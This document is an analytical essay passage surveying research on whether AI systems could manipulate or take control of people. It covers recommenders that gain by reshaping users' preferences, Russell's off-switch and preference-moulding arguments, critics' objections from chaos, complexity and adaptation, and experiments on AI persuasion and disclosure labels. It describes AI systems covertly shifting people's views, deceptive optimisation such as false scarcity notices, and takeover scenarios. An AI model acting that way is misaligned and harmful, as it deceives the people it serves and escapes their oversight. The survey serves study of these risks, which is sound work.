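Carroll and colleagues compare these choices using the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates them and scores an exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stops exposing him, he returns to his earlier self.

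Suppose the system uses Bob's current preferences. The first two exposures cancel out and the third puts the system ahead, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him and keeping him converted. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Using Bob's final preferences is even worse. Judging in hindsight has some merit, since people's views often mature, but it gives Bob's first objection no weight, so the system gains by converting him even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to be similar. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can gain by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative.

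Optimising for initial preferences seems safer, since the system gets no credit for satisfying wants that it created. The system leaves Bob alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and draws him back if he loses interest. This blocks a change that Bob might later be glad of. The objective can even cause a change, as in an example the paper adapts from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

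The paper examines five more objectives, which have similar problems. The first uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This allows for natural growth but doesn't help anyone improve beyond it, and the system can still push Derek into poetry. The second is stricter and requires the system to leave that natural development unchanged, so in most of the paper's examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. The third counts only the next step, which permits clickbait. The fourth treats one set of preferences as correct, so somebody has to choose which one. The last lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system cannot do anything for him.

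The mathematics does not determine which influence is acceptable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a reluctant beginner comes to love, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would reverse their verdict.

Carroll and colleagues compare a system with a policy of doing nothing, and count it as influencing a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have under that policy. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it has this effect. They then prove a general version of the feed example. Suppose a person can be in two cognitive states, and the system can predictably and irreversibly move them from one to the other. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that uses current preferences will have an influence incentive once its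 horizon is long enough. In the feed example, the averages are 90% with the change and 60% without it. The theorem relies on the change being irreversible, and it does not establish how easily anyone can be moved from one state to the other.

### Cutting the link between influence and reward

If every way of scoring changed preferences has a flaw, designers could try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what they want for it and deliberately trying to change it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

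In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. A recommendation can affect clicks by two routes: the user likes or dislikes the item, and the item may also change the user's preferences, which affect later clicks. A system can have an incentive to control those preferences only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the preferences, to its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same kind of chain must exist for an agent to intentionally cause an outcome, using a technical definition of intention that depends on whether the outcome helps the agent score. A recommender might meet a definition like that without being aware of what it was doing.

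A path-specific objective removes the second route from the score. The trainers estimate how the user's preferences would have developed under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations, and score the system as if the preferences had developed that way. In the feed example, suppose the user would have kept clicking on 60% of items. The push still loses 2 clicks in the first ten sessions. Later sessions are scored at no more than 60%, whatever the user actually does, so the push never makes up that loss, however long the horizon.

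Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the robot is scored as if the person were still on the path, in which case the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. A recommender with this kind of objective could likewise respond to changes in users' tastes that it did not cause.

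They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but it did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to be bad, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, because they already withstand influence from many directions. But if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise that user, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still do so by accurately recommending what interests them.

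The method also depends on a good estimate of what people would have come to want. When effects unfold over more than one step, trainers cannot get this estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Either would be hard to get right for something as complicated as a person's politics.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes assistance games. In the simplest case, a person knows what they want, and a robot must satisfy those wants without knowing what they are. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and revises their probabilities as it observes the person's choices, commands and inaction.

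Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose it is considering a plan that Harriet, the human in many of Russell's examples, would value at +10 with a probability of 60% and at −10 with a probability of 40%. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it leaves the decision to Harriet, she will allow the plan if she values it and stop it if she does not, which is worth

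0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does best by leaving Harriet able to switch it off. More generally, Russell reports that a robot in this position has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. The simple calculation relies on Harriet acting on her real preferences, and he acknowledges that people often do not.

It also relies on her preferences staying the same. If the robot could first bring Harriet to like the plan, it would expect 10 instead of 6, provided its objective credits it for satisfying whatever she ends up wanting. Russell admits that a machine might subtly influence its surroundings and "gradually mold" people's preferences in directions that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda mould people to comply with existing power structures. The robot's uncertainty about what Harriet wants does not protect her, since changing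 her preferences would be one way of removing that uncertainty.

Russell can't solve this by forbidding machines to change anyone's preferences. He explains in *Human Compatible* that every experience changes people's preferences, so any useful machine will too. He sets aside what he calls updates, in which a person only learns more about preferences they already had, as when someone tries lentils for the first time and discovers that they like them.

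Russell tentatively proposes that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their own preferences may change. Many people think they could improve their preferences by travelling, joining a lively intellectual community, or spending time alone to think. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral because nobody expects them to push a person in a particular direction, though he grants that some people would strongly disagree. He is warier of nudges, which arrange choices so that people behave "better", because each nudge reflects a particular idea of a better life.

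Relying on meta-preferences is more promising than keeping people's preferences fixed, but a sufficiently persuasive machine might change those too, getting Harriet to approve of the process by which it was changing her. Russell's proposal would need a way to protect her judgement about that process from the machine, and he does not claim to have one. He recommends extreme caution about deliberately engineering preferences on a global scale, even to make people more altruistic.

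### Where differences between people come in

Russell treats human diversity mainly as a problem of aggregation. If a machine's actions affect many people who want different things, it has to weigh their interests against one another. The difficulties he lists include what to do about the preferences of evil people and how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. These are questions about how a machine built to help people should act. He does not discuss whether diversity would make it harder for a machine to change people.

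Russell thinks some of the diversity in human preferences arises because people form their preferences partly by adopting ones that would explain the behaviour of those around them. He thinks this gives cultures some independence from the homogenising effect of the brain's reward system. If he is right, a machine that changed some people's preferences might indirectly change those of others who had learned from them, though the influence of the rest of their culture would work against the change.

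The click-through argument does not depend on people being alike. A feed gets separate feedback from each user, so it can drop a push that is failing with one user and continue one that is working on another. The argument does assume that each user's past clicks are a reasonable guide to their future ones, and that the user keeps using the feed.

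## The case that people are too varied and unpredictable to control

Bostrom and Russell both assume that a machine could predict, at least roughly, how people will respond to it. Their critics doubt this. Some argue from history and everyday experience, others from the physics of chaos or the mathematics of complex systems. All conclude that greater intelligence would not by itself give a machine control over people.

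### Friction

In The New Atlantis, Elkus borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the many things that obstruct a plan, such as mistaken battlefield reports and broken machines. Elkus thinks the greatest source of friction is other people, including those on the planner's own side. Before invading Ukraine, Putin needed his secret services to find out who would fight and who would collaborate, and to stir up unrest. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him, and reassuring reports passed from informants to spies to senior officers to Putin, who was too far from events to notice that they were false. A more intelligent planner with the same informants would have received the same reports, though it might have suspected them sooner.

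Elkus's other main example is the attempt to get Americans to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. He compares the public health community, with its agencies, universities and computers, to a superintelligence because of how much information it could process. Its task was trivial compared with taking over the world, but it still failed. Besides designing a good policy, the authorities had to predict how the public would react to it. The community was made up of many organisations rather than a single mind, but Elkus argues that many doom scenarios also involve distributed AI systems that have to manipulate whole societies.

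The machines in these scenarios never meet such friction, and no accomplice sells them false information. Elkus imagines a machine that simulates its own conquest more realistically. In the simulation, hucksters cheat it, and much of the data it collects about people turns out to be fake. Its psychological model predicts that conservatives will respond to a disease by worrying about purity while liberals do as they please, but the opposite happens.

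Elkus concedes that friction does not refute the scenarios, and his examples show why. Putin's agents misled him, but tens of thousands of soldiers still crossed the border on his orders. Many Americans wore masks, though many others refused. Both plans failed because they needed most of a country to cooperate, whereas Bostrom's covert phase might need only a few accomplices. Friction would still affect those few, since a courier might take the money and throw the vials away. Hiring spare couriers would help, but it would also increase the risk of exposure.

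### Cats and emus

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski makes a more basic objection in *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk about Bostrom's book. Suppose the physicist Stephen Hawking wanted to get his cat into a carrier. If the cat refused, he could not force it in, and he could not persuade it even if he had devoted his career to cats. Cegłowski chose Hawking because he was almost completely paralysed, and a new AI system, having no body, would also have to get what it wanted by talking. Albert Einstein could have picked the cat up, but his intellect would have had little to do with it. Groups can fail too, as when Australian soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns set out in the 1930s to kill large numbers of emus and the birds defeated them by scattering. The cat argument remains popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold it approvingly.

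The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that Hawking could have hired someone to put the cat in the carrier or, with enough time, trained the cat using rewards. More importantly, people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. A stranger with only a text connection can persuade, hire or blackmail a person, but not a cat. This reply is strong because Cegłowski's example depends on two minds that share no language, while AI systems and people do share one.

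Cegłowski also gives evidence against his own argument. He recalls listening to a radio show about the paranormal while driving through Vermont at night, and becoming so convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him that he pulled over under a streetlight. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". His defence is to distrust even arguments he cannot refute if the people making them look like a cult. This doesn't require him to be as clever as the persuader, so it might work against a superintelligence too, but only if something about the source looks wrong. A machine that had been a reliable assistant for years might not arouse suspicion.

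MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Like Bostrom's comparison with beetles, this gives reason to fear that a superintelligence could defeat people, but hardly any reason to think it could master their preferences.

### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts make a more rigorous argument from chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost perfect soon becomes useless.

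Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points and bounce off at slightly different angles. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

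(2L / R) × d = 5d

and after *N* bounces it is at least 5^N × d. If *d* is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the balls are 2.4 cm apart. One could strike the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely.

Thinking harder does not help predict the ball's path, because the geometry is already simple. Measuring the ball's position five times more precisely makes only one more bounce predictable. Quantum physics prevents anyone from going much further, because measuring the position more finely than the width of an atom would make the ball's speed less certain. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than a person, but neither could predict the thirteenth.

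The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe the growth of tiny errors as a limit on forecasting that nobody can overcome, and credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz with identifying it in 1969. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit at about ten days. Beyond that, historical averages are a better guide than a detailed simulation. In March, a forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in London on 12 July but can still predict that July will probably be warmer than January.

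A superintelligence might hope to manipulate someone by copying their brain in software, trying out thousands of messages on the copy, and sending the person whichever one worked. If brains are chaotic, this method is impossible, because even a copy as accurate as physics allows would soon behave differently from the original wherever the brain was chaotic. AI Impacts estimates that chaos among neurons makes detailed predictions fail in less than a second. The superintelligence might instead have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as people do, and Heninger and Johnson infer that it would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control of anyone.

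AI Impacts regards it as proven that chaos limits some predictions, however intelligent the predictor. They think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable as a result. They consider it only plausible that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. An obvious check would be to look at the most effective brainwashing that people have carried out on one another, but the group had not done this.

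Experiments on sea slugs, lobsters and guinea pigs have found chaos in single neurons and small networks. Recordings from whole human brains are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or merely noisy. AI Impacts also describes an experiment in which neurons in a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, normally fired chaotically but fired regularly when the rabbit smelled something it had learned to recognise. If human brains respond similarly, a manipulator could make people more predictable by presenting them with things they already know.

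Chaos may also reduce the value of intelligence for long-term plans. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that detailed prediction matters most for short-term goals, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb that a very intelligent system would not apply much better than a person. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds this suggestive but points out that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects a superintelligence's advantage to be smaller than one might think, but not negligible. An AI system with both intelligence and charisma would not face the trade-off that could explain the Swedish data.

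### Minds and societies as complex systems

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that a machine could take over only if it first persuaded people to help it, which would take at least human-level intelligence. They also argue that nobody can ever build such a machine. In their view, the only way to build one would be to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that could predict the system's behaviour, and they say no such model is possible for a complex system.

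Complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, gain and lose parts, and the parts change their functions. Such systems have no fixed boundary with their surroundings, and their behaviour may depend on the distant past. Conversation is an example, because what a remark means depends on who makes it and to whom, and sometimes on a quarrel they had years ago. Since people keep saying new things in new circumstances, past conversations are not a representative sample of future ones, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no neural network could learn to converse properly from them. This goes further than saying that people differ, since it implies that even complete records of everyone's past behaviour would not cover all the ways people might behave next.

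In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) finds no proof of impossibility in Landgrebe and Smith's book. He contrasts their argument with the halting problem, for which mathematicians have proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim the same kind of impossibility, but they often write only that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model complex systems, and they appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists to rule out future discoveries. Rapaport compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

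Rapaport also questions whether a machine would need a perfect model, since people hold conversations and drive cars with very imperfect ones. He borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which the pilot of a hot-air balloon doesn't need a description of every atom in the gas. Similarly, a machine might be able to influence voters without a description of every neuron in their brains.

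The philosopher Jonathan Simon raises a similar difficulty in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023). Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent beings must cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market. Simon replies that if coping requires an accurate model, people do not cope either, and if rough models are enough, machines can use them too. He also distinguishes predicting a particular hurricane from simulating a realistic one that never existed. He argues that AI builders need only the second kind of model, since they want human-level intelligence and not an exact copy of a particular person.

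Simon's distinction supports the possibility of human-level AI well, but the possibility of manipulation less well. To steer Tom, a machine needs to predict what he will do, and a realistic simulation of a man like him may not be enough. Such a simulation might be enough to shift the average opinion of a million men like Tom. Landgrebe and Smith could therefore be wrong about AI and still be partly right about how hard it is to steer a particular person.

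Landgrebe and Smith are almost certainly wrong about AI. They wrote that engineers will never build a machine with even a crow's general cognitive performance, and they titled one chapter "Why machines will not master human language". By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters. Developers achieved all this without emulating anyone's nervous system, although Landgrebe and Smith had said there was no other way. A defender could reply that these systems still do not cope with the whole of human life as well as people do, which is roughly what the book requires of human-level AI. But AI systems can already persuade people, whether or not they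 count as human-level, so this reply would not save the argument about takeover.

An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), who had already cited language models as evidence against the book, suggests that complexity may make it impossible to guarantee that an AI system is safe, rather than impossible to build one. If nobody can predict complex systems, then people may be unable to predict advanced AI systems, which are also complex.

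### Does control require prediction?

These critics differ a good deal, but much of what they say fits a single argument:

1. Controlling people requires predicting them.
2. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict people.
3. So nobody, however intelligent, can control people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "predict" could mean forecasting exactly what a person will do or merely knowing what tends to work. Heninger and Johnson give good reasons to accept the second premise in the exact sense. In the looser sense it is false, because some human behaviour is predictable even long in advance, as AI Impacts accepts. Researchers have measured how predictable individual lives and choices are. The first premise is plausible only in the looser sense, that a controller needs some idea of what tends to work.

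A large group's behaviour can be highly predictable even when each person's choice is not. Suppose that 10,000 people eat at a chain of restaurants one evening, and each has a 30% chance of ordering lentils, which a waiter's recommendation raises to 40%. If the customers decide independently, the total with recommendations will almost certainly be between 3,850 and 4,150, compared with about 3,000 without them. This doesn't help anyone who needs a particular customer to order lentils, since that customer will probably still order something else. The total is also much less predictable if customers copy one another, because a single complaint might then put a whole restaurant off lentils. Elkus's mask example may partly be a case of this, since people followed others on their own side.

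The reconstructed argument also leaves out that predicting behaviour is not enough to control it. Hawking might have predicted with complete confidence that his cat would stay out of the carrier, and still have been unable to get it in. A machine could likewise predict which engineer would refuse every bribe, and still be unable to bribe that engineer. Cegłowski's point therefore holds here even if people are highly predictable.

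The argument from unpredictability is much stronger against long plans that nobody adjusts along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI system says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan absurd. Even a much less delicate plan with ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of working, would succeed only 11% of the time.

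But a controller can correct its course. If it notices each failure and has time for one more attempt with the same chance of success, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan 66% of the time, even though the controller is no better at predicting people. Heninger observes that professional pinball players also do without long forecasts. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so that it spends as little time as possible in the chaotic parts of the table. How much a controller must know to correct itself successfully is covered by separate mathematics.

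The counter-reply is that correction requires continued contact. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather, by seeding clouds for example, but would have to adjust their efforts every day to keep it under control. Controlling a brain might require intervening inside it more than once a second, if chaos amplifies disturbances all the way up from individual atoms. But if those disturbances average out at some larger scale, such as the firing of neurons, AI Impacts thinks the important uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might be able to control. Either way, somebody who ends the conversation or spends a month in the mountains without a phone is out of the controller's reach until they return.

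How much this protects people depends on how often they break contact. Many carry a phone everywhere and consult the same few services every day, so a system that ran one of those services could adjust its approach often. Continued contact also gives people more chances to notice the system's influence and respond.

A controller can sometimes control people without staying in contact by steering them into situations that are hard to leave. For example, a salesman who persuades Tom to sign a two-year contract for lentil deliveries never needs to speak to him again. But the contract only controls what gets delivered. To control what Tom wants without staying in touch, the salesman would have to give him a taste for lentils that lasted on its own for two years, despite other people's cooking and advertisements.

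## The case that people and institutions adapt

A restaurant whose customers trust its waiters can sell more lentils by having the waiters recommend them. If it starts using recommendations to get rid of leftovers, customers will learn that the recommended dish is often the worst on the menu, and some will order something else. The restaurant's prediction that customers would follow recommendations was correct at first, but acting on it in this way made it false.

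A critic who accepts that people follow patterns a machine could learn can still argue that people change their behaviour once somebody exploits those patterns, as Elkus's Uber and Lyft drivers did. This objection is therefore separate from the one about unpredictability.

### Managers and contrarians

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can manage a society by predicting it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* summarises his four sources of unpredictability. Nobody can predict a radically new idea, such as the wheel, because describing it in advance would amount to inventing it. People cannot predict their own actions before deciding on them, which also makes the effects of those actions on others hard to predict. Social life resembles a game in which the players try to predict one another. Finally, small accidents can decide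 large events.

The resemblance to a game matters most for adaptation because a person who feels studied may deliberately behave differently, whereas an accident does not respond to a manipulator. MacIntyre thinks people need to remain partly opaque to others, and that everyone tries to make the rest of society predictable while staying unpredictable themselves.

MacIntyre argues that managers' expertise in controlling social life is a myth. *MacIntyre on Virtue and Organisation* (Beadle and Moore, 2006) explains that managers claim authority because they can supposedly control parts of social life. Such control would require generalisations as reliable as those of natural science, and MacIntyre argues that no such generalisations exist. He accepts that managers affect people, sometimes gravely, but denies that they have much success in producing the effects they intend.

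This sets too high a standard for manipulation in general. MacIntyre accepts that social scientists have found generalisations that usually hold, and the book-selling chatbot needed only generalisations of that kind. His argument is stronger against mastery, which requires reliable results over many years. He considers the total control imagined by Aldous Huxley and George Orwell impossible, because any organisation attempting it would become rigid and inefficient. But he adds that the voices from Auschwitz and the Gulag "tell us just how long that long run is".

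Philosophers had already disagreed about an earlier version of MacIntyre's argument. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected it, pointing out that it would make social science impossible. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but thought it did not need to appeal to unpredictability. In Taylor's view, many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of an event are part of what it is. For example, a customer who starts to see a waiter's friendly advice as a sales pitch is in a different kind of conversation, even if the waiter says the same words.

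Another philosopher, Michael Scriven (1965), tried to prove in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagines a person who cares more about surprising a predictor than about getting the best option, as poker players and generals often do. Suppose such a person, Clara, must turn left or right. She knows everything the predictor knows about her and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that she would turn left, she would turn right, and vice versa. So the information, if true, cannot imply either choice, and even a perfect psychologist could not rationally predict what she will do.

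Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this proof. The predictor and Clara each have to calculate what the other will calculate, and Scriven assumes that both can finish. But the more computing power one has, the more the other needs, so there may be no amounts that would let both finish. If only the predictor finishes, Clara can't find out the prediction in time to defy it. Lewis and Richardson accept only that for any predictor, there could be someone it cannot predict. If the predictor were a superintelligence, that someone would probably not be an unaided human.

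Clara can also defend herself by tossing a coin, as Scriven discusses, which does not require her to out-think anyone. With ten options, choosing at random cuts the predictor's chance of being right to one in ten. But she would also give up the option she likes best nine times out of ten, so she would want to do this only when she suspects that someone is exploiting her. Scriven points out that a predictor with secret information about her should likewise hold it back until the gain is very large, since using it may reveal that the predictor has it. Clara might therefore see no reason to toss a coin until it was too late.

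### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists cannot judge a new policy from relationships observed under an old one, because people's expectations change along with the policy. Suppose unemployment has usually fallen when prices rose unexpectedly, because firms mistook the general rise for extra demand for their own products and hired more workers. If a government raised inflation every year to create jobs, firms would come to expect it and would no longer hire extra workers when prices rose.

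The Lucas critique limits the earlier point that a crowd is predictable even when its members are not. The number of lentil orders among 10,000 diners is easy to forecast only while diners respond to recommendations as they did before. If the restaurants abuse those recommendations, the share of diners who order lentils changes, and a larger crowd doesn't make the old forecast more accurate.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, places the Lucas critique in a longer debate about whether forecasts can be right when people respond to them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the response. Suppose that 70% of voters would support a candidate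 if there were no forecast, but that some of them stay at home if she seems sure to win, so that a forecast of *p* per cent gives her

70 − p/4

per cent of the vote. A pollster who publishes 70 will be badly wrong, since she will get 52.5. One who publishes 56 will be exactly right.

Scriven objected that there may be no such number if people respond abruptly, for example if a large group deserts the candidate as soon as any forecast shows her winning. Perdomo proves that even then, forecasters can efficiently learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, provided they can choose their forecasts partly at random. Such forecasts may not be useful, because they can match outcomes on average without explaining any of the differences between them. But the result shows that people's responses to a prediction do not by themselves make accurate prediction impossible.

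### Optimisation that undermines itself

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise version of the adaptation argument for AI. It argues that developers usually train AI systems as if the world would not respond to them, and that even an extremely capable system trained this way is unlikely to cooperate well with people, institutions and other AI systems. The paper is about cooperation and does not claim that people are safe from manipulation.

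They start from the Markov decision process, the model that Carroll and colleagues extended. In it, P(s′|s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the system takes action *a*. Training treats these probabilities, called the transition dynamics, as fixed. But once developers deploy a system with a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, others notice and adapt. The probabilities then depend on the policy:

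P_π(s′|s, a) ≠ P(s′|s, a)

The same action in the same situation now has different results because the system has been acting that way. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the system's expected total score if the world still behaved as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy is its expected total score in actual use.

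Their opening example is set in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Pricing algorithms treat the bookings as real demand and raise prices. The restaurants are fully booked but have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though every system has pursued its objective flawlessly.

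Trivedi and colleagues call optimisation self-undermining at the point where changes that raise the score on historical data lower it in use. In symbols,

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

where ∇ marks the direction in which adjusting the policy raises each score fastest. A negative product means that the two directions conflict.

For example, take an online shop that sends each customer *n* false "last one left" notices a week, up to ten. In its old data, when such notices were rare, each one brought in 5 extra sales. In use, customers trust the notices less as they become more common:

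sales expected from old data = 100 + 5n

sales in use = 100 + 5n − n²/2

| False notices per week | Sales expected from old data | Sales in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 112.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 100 |

Up to five notices, the shop sells more with each one it adds, though the gain is smaller than it expects. Beyond five, each extra notice lowers sales even though the shop expects it to raise them. At ten, the shop sells 50 fewer items than it expects, and no more than it would have sold without any tricks.

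Trivedi and colleagues prove that optimisation undermines itself under certain conditions. The pattern the system exploits must depend on others behaving as before, and the others must respond smoothly and strongly enough, in ways that lower the system's score. These conditions are plausible for contests such as the decades-long one between search engines and spammers, but much less plausible for some kinds of influence over people.

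### Planning for the response

The shop could avoid most of its losses by taking its customers' distrust into account. Computer scientists call such problems performative prediction, meaning prediction that can change what it predicts (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced the framework, distinguishes a stable solution, which is the best choice given the behaviour it has produced, from an optimal solution, which is the best choice after accounting for how each choice would change behaviour.

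Suppose the shop keeps adding notices as long as one more would bring in sales at customers' current level of trust. It stops at ten, when nobody believes the notices any more. That number is stable because the shop can't gain by changing it while trust is that low, but the notices bring in no extra sales. A shop that takes the loss of trust into account sends five and gets 12.5 extra sales. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) studies how to look for optimal solutions directly, and warns that methods for finding stable ones can end up at the worst solution available. In this example, customers' adaptation gives the shop a reason to deceive them less often, but not to stop.

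Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an AI system can escape the problem by modelling how others will respond. A powerful new system creates situations that historical data doesn't cover. People who expect a prediction may react to it, so the system has to model how they model the system, and so on without end. There are also far too many possible combinations of people, institutions and algorithms to work through. They cite financial markets, where decades of sophisticated modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts because traders compete away any pattern they can exploit.

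These are good reasons to doubt that a system could foresee all the effects of its deployment, but the shop does not need to. It can add notices one at a time and stop when sales fall. Financial markets are also an unusually hard case, since traders have money, computers and a strong incentive to spot patterns before their rivals. Few people have comparable means of finding out whether a chatbot is biased. An AI assistant that checked other systems' messages for its user might partly make up for this, provided that it was not the manipulator itself.

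Trivedi and colleagues also argue that control based on perfect prediction would still be illegitimate, because people in an open society are entitled to challenge decisions that affect them. This argument gives developers a reason not to build such systems, but a misaligned system would take it into account only if people could act on their objections.

### What adaptation requires

People can resist influence only if they notice it in time and have an alternative. A shop's customers can see that the "last" item is still on sale the next day, but a reader whose news feed becomes slightly angrier each month has nothing to compare it with. However, hiding influence may weaken it, so influence strong enough to matter may often be noticeable. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion barely changed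 people's opinions.

Trivedi and colleagues point out that developers can change an AI system within days, while people take weeks, months or years to develop new skills, laws and cultural norms. If people need six months to see through a trick and a system finds a new one every month, about six tricks will be working at any time. People would do better if they learned to distrust the source instead of each trick separately.

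They also need an alternative. A shopper can switch to another shop, but a driver who depends on one app for an income may be unable to leave it. Trivedi and colleagues warn that habits, infrastructure and the advantages of using what everyone else uses can lock people into a bad arrangement even after they recognise that it is bad.

Most importantly, people may adapt in ways that help the system. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, which would make them rely on it more. They also describe how radiologists who use AI might lose the practice they need to catch its mistakes. In Russell's click-through argument, the changes in users' tastes would also help the feed get clicks. Influence that people enjoy need not provoke resistance. The proof that optimisation undermines itself does not apply when people's responses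 raise the system's score.

### Warnings and labels

If people adapt when they recognise an attempt to influence them, telling them about it should weaken its effect. Experiments suggest that this depends on what they learn. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read policy messages that moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some saw a label saying AI wrote the message, others saw one saying a human did, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds.

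Earlier results were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, so experiments that measure attitudes before and after people read an argument are better evidence of whether they resist persuasion.

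*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. The experiment ran in July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1. When people were also told which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had been instructed to persuade them and conceal this aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

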